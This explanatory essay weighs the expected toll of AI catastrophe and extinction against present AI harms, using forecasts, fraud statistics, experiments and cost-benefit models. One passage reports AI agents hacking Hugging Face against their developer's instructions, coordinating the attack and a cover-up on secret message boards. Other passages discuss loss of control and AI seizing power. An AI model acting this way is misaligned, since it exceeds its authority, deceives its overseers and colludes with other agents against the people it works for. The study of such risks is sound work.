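If only irreversible harm counts, a catastrophe from which humanity recovers is excluded, no matter how many people it kills. With r at 5%, this removes about 1.7 of the 2.13 percentage points that superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe. If a survivable catastrophe kills 20% of humanity on average, it also removes about 27 million of the 58 million expected deaths their forecasts imply. Extinction accounts for 52% of those expected deaths but 81% of the irreversible risk, before disempowerment is added.

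A small chance of disempowerment without mass death is enough to reduce extinction to half of the irreversible total. With r again at 5%, the probability needed is 0.29% on the superforecasters' figures and 2.55% on the AI experts' figures.

The 2023 skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters, gave the two low-well-being outcomes a combined probability of 6.5% by 2100. If one in 20 of those futures were permanent, they would add about 0.3 percentage points to the superforecasters' total for irreversible outcomes, and extinction's share of that total would fall to 48%. If one in four were permanent, that share would fall to 18%. The concerned group gave the same outcomes only 3%, so even if one in four were permanent, extinction would make up 71% of the AI experts' total. For people who think extinction by AI is very unlikely, the largest irreversible risk may therefore be a future in which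 most people survive.

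## Do today's widespread AI harms outweigh the risk of catastrophe?

Some critics think forecasts of extinction and disempowerment already get too much attention, because AI is hurting people now in ways that governments could stop. The present harms that anyone has counted are much smaller than the expected death toll of an AI catastrophe this century. But they may be larger than the expected toll over just the next few years, depending on the forecast.

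### The case for putting present harms first

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) is one of the best replies. Lazar and colleagues accept that a future AI might wipe out humanity, but they think a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They say most of the signatories believe runaway AI is some way off. Meanwhile, AI is already doing concentrated harm, and societies can act on it without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Lazar and colleagues also ask why anyone would trust a society to control future AI if it won't do the hard work of dealing with the AI it has.

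This argument depends only on the premise that many certain harms, which people know how to reduce, together outweigh a speculative one that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Extinction doesn't have to be impossible, or even very unlikely, for the argument to hold.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender go further, arguing in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that present harms are the real threat and that the danger of extinction is imaginary. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They also include harm to the contractors, often poorly paid, who label disturbing material so that chatbots won't repeat it.

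Bender had taken a similar position in March 2023 with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development had cited the four's well-known paper on language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They published a formal response on March 31, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In the summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attribute the harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

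A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took the same side, urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru still calls claims of existential risk overblown. She says the industry is instead engaged in "regulatory capture", gaining control of the rules that should restrain it. On this account, AI companies describe their products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so they can avoid liability under existing laws.

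Much of the dispute is about executives' motives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing harms people already know about.

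Phillips (2026), writing from the political left in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, disagrees and argues that a danger can be real even after false alarms. Phillips notes that many of the people who want stronger precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. Executives' interests are a good reason to discount their warnings, but not the estimates of the 2022 superforecasters, who had no AI company to promote and still gave extinction a probability above zero.

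The word "speculative" also fits less well than it did in 2023. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators found that about 1,200 of them had coordinated the attack, and an attempt to cover it up, on message boards they had secretly built for themselves (Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). Nobody died, and an attack like this is far from causing extinction, but AI systems have now acted together against their developer's instructions.

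The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar*. The paper starts from a basic safety rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price treats that as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the human species. Under this rule, people who want to ignore the risk need a much stronger case than people who want to examine it.

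That is a good reply to *Nature*, but it doesn't refute the view of Lazar and colleagues, who want extinction discussed without it dominating the conversation. Even when a risk is far too large to ignore, the next million dollars may do more good spent on something else.

### What has anyone counted?

The best figures are for online fraud. Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Most of those losses have no known connection with AI. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time that year, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts them at 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of the total.

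The FBI warns that this figure could be an underestimate, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and someone who falls for a good deepfake may never learn that AI was involved. But the figure could also overstate the losses AI caused, because it covers complaints that mention AI, and a swindler who used a chatbot to write emails might have stolen the same money without one. Investment scams make up $632 million of the total, and they cost people a great deal before chatbots existed.

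A better measure of AI's contribution would compare losses with AI and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel for a similar comparison, between slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion gap is roughly what the experts think faster progress would cost that year, though the slow scenario also includes plenty of AI.

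Deaths linked to chatbots are much harder to count. Several families have sued AI companies for wrongful death, but a lawsuit doesn't prove that a chatbot caused a death, and suicide rarely has a single cause. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, more than a million people, had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed or how many it encouraged to get help.

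There is no worldwide total for wrongful automated decisions, and the best-known cases often involve little AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 welfare recipients in the late 2010s. The scheme is good evidence of what careless automation can do to people, but it hardly counts as an AI harm because it worked by averaging people's yearly income, which is simple arithmetic.

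Incident databases don't fill the gap. The AI Incident Database has few fatal cases, and its size depends on what journalists report as well as on what goes wrong.

War may matter more than everything else on this list, and Lennard includes AI weapons among the harms that talk of doom obscures. An army that uses AI to choose its targets might kill thousands of people, but nobody knows how many of them it would have killed without AI.

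### A comparison in deaths

At the illustrative price used earlier, $10 million per death prevented, the AI-related fraud in the FBI's report is equivalent to about 89 deaths a year. That surely understates the total harm from AI today, so a much higher figure is worth trying too.

If Americans lose ten times as much to AI fraud as the FBI counted, and the rest of the world loses three times as much as Americans do, the total is about $36 billion a year, or the equivalent of 3,600 deaths at $10 million per death. If chatbots also cause one in 100 of the world's roughly 700,000 suicides each year, which is a guess with no good evidence behind it, present harms are equivalent to roughly 11,000 deaths a year.

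The table shows the expected deaths implied by several forecasts of catastrophe, assuming a population of 8 billion. Each yearly average covers the time from the date of the forecast to the end of the forecast period.

| Forecast | Probability | Expected deaths | Average per year | Equivalent in money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022), AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 30 million | 390,000 | $3.9 trillion |
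| Best reciprocal scores (2022), AI extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | 7 million | 90,000 | $900 billion |
| Superforecasters (2022), AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| Superforecasters (2022), AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | At least 80,000 | At least 10,000 | At least $100 billion |
| LEAP experts (2026), AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | At least 2.4 million | At least 530,000 | At least $5.3 trillion |

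(The catastrophe figures are minimums because they assume that each catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity.)

Over the century, the expected harm from extinction is about 35 times the generous estimate of present harms using the superforecasters' figure, and about 8 times using the figure from forecasters with the best reciprocal scores. Undercounting present harms is unlikely to explain a gap that large. To match the superforecasters' average, present harms would have to cost $3.9 trillion a year, more than 4,000 times the losses from AI-related fraud that the FBI recorded.

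If we look only as far as 2030, the same superforecasters' figures put present harms at about 11 times the expected deaths from extinction, and about equal to the minimum for all catastrophes. The answer changes because superforecasters expected nearly all the danger to come later. Their forecasts imply about 120,000 expected deaths a year from extinction between 2030 and 2050, and 560,000 a year in the second half of the century.

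The answer reverses again under the LEAP experts' forecasts. They give catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% probability, which makes its expected harm at least 48 times the generous estimate of present harms. Even for a world of slow AI progress, they give a probability of 0.08%, which implies at least 640,000 expected deaths by 2030, or about 140,000 a year.

For the next few years, the LEAP figure is probably the better guide. The superforecasters made their 2030 forecasts before ChatGPT came out and badly underestimated AI's progress. But nobody has tested either group's accuracy on events this rare. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% by 100 would lower the expected deaths from extinction to 3,900 a year, well below the estimate of present harms. A correction that large is not absurd, given that a change in the question moved the public's median answer 600,000-fold. The correction could also be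 upward, since the AI experts' 3% gives about 3 million expected deaths a year.

What people do now might affect the risk from AI in 2070. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who say that technology tends to follow the path early decisions set, so today's choices could heavily limit later ones. If nothing done now could affect that later risk, a present-harms advocate would be right to object that the century average is misleading and that this year's harms should be compared with this year's risk.

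### What the death toll leaves out

Adding up deaths gives everyone's losses equal weight, but present AI harms fall mostly on people with little power to prevent them. Hanna and Bender mention heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families, for example. Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers, governments and regulators the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a form of moral hazard, in which the people best placed to prevent a harm have less reason to do so if somebody else suffers it.

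Money is also a bad measure of harm to poor people. The average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints was about $40,000, which could be a minor setback for one victim but wipe out another's retirement savings. Giving extra weight to harms to disadvantaged people would partly correct for this. If we count every present harm five times, the generous estimate rises from 11,000 to 55,000 deaths a year. That is still below the lower of the two century averages for extinction, but no longer far below it.

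Some harms wrong people in a way that no weighting can capture. If police arrest a man because a face-recognition system confused him with someone else, he has a claim against them, and a larger danger elsewhere doesn't weaken it. Courts don't refuse to hear a case on the grounds that the money would save more lives if spent on vaccines. This is a strong argument for enforcing people's rights whatever the forecasts are, but it is less useful for dividing a research budget, where nobody has a prior claim to the money.

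Other harms are hard to measure in money. Hanna and Bender compare AI-generated text to a pollutant that makes trustworthy information harder to find. AI may also help governments watch and censor their citizens. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Most people would count such a change among AI's worst effects, even if it killed few people.

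In the Delphi study, experts rated familiar and unprecedented harms on a single scale, and the scores were very close. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the concentration of power had 3.47, and false information came fifth. Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, including environmental harm and "inequality & unemployment". This gives the present-harms side some support from a panel that took catastrophe seriously, but the study's scale puts a million deaths and extinction on the same level.

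### The good that one more dollar does

Even a complete measure of both problems wouldn't settle where to spend money, because the larger problem may be harder to reduce.

Suppose a $10 million program cuts today's AI harms by 0.1% for one year. On the generous estimate, this does as much good as saving 11 lives. To match that, the same money spent on preventing extinction would have to lower the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate by only about one part in 2.8 million. The required reduction is one part in 640,000 using the figure from the best reciprocal scorers, and about one part in 700 counting only the superforecasters' extinction risk to 2030.

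The program's managers could never find out whether they had achieved even the one part in 2.8 million. They might achieve far more, or nothing, or they might make things worse by speeding up a dangerous line of research. The managers of a fraud program can at least compare victims' losses before and after it. This is the strongest part of Lazar and colleagues' argument, because money can be better spent on a problem that people know how to fix, even if that problem is much smaller.

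However, the neglect of catastrophic risk is a reason to spend more on it. The first people to work on a problem usually find the cheapest improvements, which may be why participants in the 2022 tournament ranked AI first for extra funding. Among present harms, a small sum might likewise do more for victims of a little-known hiring program than for victims of deepfakes, which already worry nearly everyone.

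Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on urgent risks while resources are limited, but that policymakers also seek to understand the existential threat. Price, by contrast, thinks limited resources are a reason to study the two kinds of risk together, because separate groups of specialists would be inefficient.

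### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven told Scientific American that vague notions of extinction serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. If so, even a true warning about extinction can distract people from those problems. Political scientists have tested part of this claim.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, all on a single topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ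 in content but not in style. A control group read no headlines.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second experiment asked instead how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and the third asked all three questions. If talk of extinction is a distraction, people who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. These are the average differences between the two groups, in points on each scale:

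| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about existential risk. In the first experiment, they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, whereas a distraction would have made them less worried. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and dozens of tests will produce a few effects by chance, so they corrected their results for the number of tests. Only the two results in the top row and the +0.18 clearly remain significant after that correction.

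One result fits the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After the correction, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. The drop disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category. The drop was probably a fluke, though the third experiment wasn't an exact repeat, since half of the participants in the second were British and none in the third were.

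In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They also rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd if existential harm means the end of humanity. Many participants may have used the scale to express general seriousness rather than to compare outcomes, so the ratings are a poor guide to how the public would weigh one against the other.

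These experiments can't fully settle *Nature*'s complaint, which was about more than public opinion. They measured attitudes just after people had read five headlines. Readers can worry about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking the results as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems.

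Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilize people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern about AI. If that is right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

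The survey by Grace and colleagues found that many AI researchers already worry about both today's widespread harms and catastrophe. Grace told Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful".

### Common causes and competing remedies

Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The argument is strongest for problems with a common cause. A company that rushes to release a product before its rivals may skip tests that would have caught a chatbot encouraging self-harm, as well as tests of whether an agent can escape its developer's control. Independent testing, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help prevent both failures. Lazar and colleagues want institutions of this kind, which reduce today's harms and prepare society for new ones.

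Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack. AI agents did present harm by breaking into a real company's systems, and the attack was also the clearest warning so far that developers can lose control of large groups of agents. Better security would have been the right response even if extinction were impossible.

A remedy for both today's harms and catastrophe may still work much better for one than the other. Gebru wants courts to hold AI companies liable under existing laws. Liability can work well for fraud or a wrongful death, because a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it. It works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, since bankruptcy limits what the owners can lose. It can help prevent extinction only indirectly, by making companies more careful in general.

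Sometimes the remedies conflict. A law that allows only a few approved companies to train the strongest models might lower the chance of a catastrophe while giving those companies more power, which Lazar and colleagues fear. Scanning private conversations for signs of weapon-making could stop an attack but would also expose ordinary users to surveillance. Other remedies address only one kind of harm. Research on whether an AI is hiding its goals won't raise the pay of the people who label its training data, and a ban on deepfake pornography won't keep an AI from seizing power.

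Phillips reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime. A pause could delay new kinds of fraud as well as a loss of control over AI, but it would not help workers whose employers already use software to underpay them.

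## What if only people alive today count?

Governments put a price on deaths when they decide whether a road barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost. They can apply the same method to extinction risk without taking a view about people not yet born.

Suppose a program would cut by 0.1 percentage points the risk that everyone in the United States dies. In a population of 340 million, that prevents 340,000 expected deaths. At $13 million per statistical life, the program is worth about $4.4 trillion, or $13,000 per person. An equal cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills a fifth of Americans is worth a fifth as much, about $880 billion.

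If only living people count, it hardly matters whether a disaster is permanent. A collapse that lasts 200 years is as bad for them as one that lasts forever, because none of them would see the recovery. The chance that survivors never rebuild therefore doesn't affect the expected harm. The harm then divides roughly as expected deaths do, and extinction made up about half of the superforecasters' total expected deaths from AI.

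### A package of precautions

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, far above the forecasters' threshold. Using Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one at 17% over a century and about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives the average American a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

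Their main calculation has four steps:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of no more than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. That saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
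4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans alive today, so the benefits cover the package's cost even if nobody else counts. With less cautious assumptions, including a cut of 0.5 points and a value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest step is the assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. If Ord is right, the package would need to remove only about a twentieth of the decade's risk. Superforecasters were less worried, and a 3% chance of 5 billion deaths by 2100 would fit between their estimates of 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction. That is about 0.4% per decade, so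 the package would have to remove a quarter of the risk.

Most of the package doesn't depend on such forecasts, though. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, about $300 billion is for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost per year. At most $10 billion is for AI. On the same cautious assumptions, that money pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

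Shulman and Thornley want governments to use this argument instead of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. If the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice today to prevent it is justified. A government might have to build sealed underground colonies and pay for them by cutting pensions and medical care, which voters wouldn't accept. The American judge Richard Posner had made a similar point in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), an early use of the value of life to argue for spending more against existential risks.

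Longtermism would still add a reason to fund refuges that help civilization recover after a disaster. These do little for most people alive now, so they might fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund them as far as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. They also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy, which is plausible only if the cheaper measures provide most of the reduction.

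### How much to spend on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones recommends far larger sums for AI alone. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

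This is the most that removing the entire risk could be worth. Jones also builds a model in which money removes only part of it. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1%. In a third of the simulations, the optimum is to spend nothing, because the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. These figures ignore future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

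The recommended spending percentages seem inconsistent with the paper's own value of $10 million per life. The baseline recommendation, 15.8% of GDP for ten years, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but the spending costs about $134,000 per person. The equations seem to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with only one year of lost consumption. If they counted all ten years of lost consumption, the baseline recommendation would be zero. Giving up a full year's GDP, $85,000 per person, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000.

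That zero depends on a very pessimistic guess about how much risk spending would remove. The baseline implies that the first $1 billion would remove only about one part in 42,000 of the removable risk. It would pay for itself if it removed one part in 17,000. If we replace the 1% risk with the superforecasters' expected deaths from AI, spread evenly over the century, the break-even point rises to about one part in 1,600. Nobody has measured how well safety work reduces risk, but the first billion spent on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the thousandth. The case for spending billions of dollars is therefore much stronger than the case for spending 15.8% of GDP.

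### How much risk is growth worth?

An earlier paper turns the question around and asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds that the answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. A number called γ measures this in the formula for a person's well-being at consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

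where ū is a constant that sets how good it is to be alive. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never rise above ū.

In the simpler of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their yearly consumption. People should keep running the AI until that multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10. With γ at 1, this takes 40 years. By then, people are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the stopping point is a multiple of 5, below the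 starting value of 6, so they should never start running the AI.

The second model has a single one-off risk and compares life with AI to ordinary growth of 2% a year. These are the highest extinction risks worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and life expectancy doubles to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
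| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because people soon have nearly everything consumption can give them. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a person can directly weigh the years of life that medicine would add against the years that extinction would take away.

Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing, and much of economics assumes a higher value. The models leave out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds that option, along with economic growth that doesn't come from AI. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks.

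### Bostrom's case for launching soon

If a doubled lifespan can justify a 29% risk of extinction, a much longer one can justify a higher risk. Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His earlier work did much to make extinction a serious concern, but this paper deliberately counts only people who already exist. They will all die anyway, at a rate of 170,000 a day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

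The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, increases expected lifespan if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If the technology adds only 20 years, the break-even risk is 33%. It also falls if people care less about years that are far away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the longer life is worth less than twice the shorter one, and the break-even risk is 44%.

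People don't have to choose between launching now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety improves. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 19%. By then, another year's wait would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

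The death rate in this formula is too high for short delays. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of humanity a year, because most people are far from old age. With 0.8% in the formula, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. (The true figure would be somewhat higher after a long delay, since the people waiting would have grown older.)

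In later versions of the model, safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of these versions, the best course is to build that system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into military programs or less cooperative countries.

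Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, argued that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, since someone who would otherwise have waited might launch a somewhat safer AI.

### Living people care about more than their own lifespans

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the push to accelerate AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000, and objects that the paper never mentions consent. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

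Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a related objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that counting only existing people's own years of life ignores their wish for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that it is useful to work out one moral view at a time, and that governments mostly serve their current citizens and spend little on the distant future.

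Bostrom is right about governments, but someone can care little about the year 3000 and still care a lot that humanity doesn't end. Kulveit's objection also fits cost-benefit analysis better than Bostrom's model does, because cost-benefit analysis is supposed to measure what living people will pay for, whatever their reasons. If they would pay to keep humanity going after their own deaths, the analysis should count that money, even though it gives no weight to unborn people.

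Other readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. If a few powerful people kept control of a superintelligence, they could hold everyone else in servitude. Very long lives would make this worse, and would make permanence matter again, because people alive today could suffer under such a regime for centuries. Another reader asked why the main analysis gave so little attention to longevity medicine as another route to longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress there would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence.

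### Does the price of small risks apply to extinction?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life largely from the extra wages people get for dangerous jobs, and from what they pay for things like bike helmets and smoke alarms. Those risks are small, and the rest of the world carries on if the person dies.

These prices don't scale up indefinitely, because someone who pays $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death usually can't pay $1.3 million to avoid a 1-in-10 chance. A cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, priced at $13,000 per person, is still roughly within the method's range, but a cut of 10 points is far outside it.

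The method also gives the same result whether people die separately or together. Jones acknowledges that in the models, the certain death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person faces the same chance of dying, and that many people feel the two are different. Bostrom notes that the risk in the simple model could also stand for the expected share of humanity killed. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would therefore also pass the test, with an average of 42 years per person instead of 40. Hardly anyone would accept that. Yet a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues, since in the first case the surviving 3% could have children.

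*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) claims that the harm of total destruction is effectively infinite, not just ten times the harm of destroying a tenth. If so, cost-benefit analysis fails for extinction. But the argument relies on the value of the future that extinction would prevent, so someone who counts only people alive today can't use it.

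Risk aversion can shift the split between survivable disasters and extinction in either direction. Suppose a survivable catastrophe kills 20% of humanity and halves the survivors' consumption for the rest of their lives. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, halving consumption removes a sixth of the value of being alive. This raises the catastrophe's harm from 0.2 lives per person to 0.33 and lowers extinction's share of the superforecasters' expected harm from 52% to 39%. With γ at 3, which represents a stronger aversion to poverty, the survivors' losses count for more and extinction's share falls to 35%.

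A dislike of very large death tolls works the other way. Suppose harm is proportional to the share of humanity killed, raised to a power k. When k is 1, every death counts equally. When k is 2, a catastrophe that kills a fifth of humanity is only a twenty-fifth as bad as extinction. This is extinction's share of expected harm if a survivable catastrophe kills 20% and does no other damage:

| Forecasters and cause | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
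|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| AI experts, AI | 63% | 79% | 89% |
| Best reciprocal scores, AI | 20% | 36% | 56% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 9% | 17% | 32% |

We can't estimate k from wages for dangerous jobs, because they concern one death at a time. Someone who cares most about equality might put k below 1, since extinction leaves no bereaved survivors and no unlucky minority. Researchers could estimate it better by asking people how much they would pay to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies, and how much they would pay to avoid the certain death of one person in every 1,000.

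## What changes if future generations count?

If only living people count, a war that kills 99% of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this was badly wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, since that war would kill nearly everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

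Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. If the surviving 1%, about 80 million people at today's population, eventually rebuilt, their descendants could have nearly all of that time, whereas the second war would leave no survivors to rebuild.

Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. For classical utilitarians, the loss would be the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a lot about science, art and progress toward a just world, and they would expect the greatest achievements to lie ahead. The future can therefore be valuable for reasons other than the number of people who would live in it.

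One objection to counting future generations is that people who never exist can't miss anything, so their absence is bad for nobody. Parfit later called principles that imply this "deeply mistaken", though not obviously so. One of his reasons is that large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. If a government chooses a risky form of nuclear energy and an accident kills people centuries later, those people would probably never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for any of them, yet it still seems wrong.

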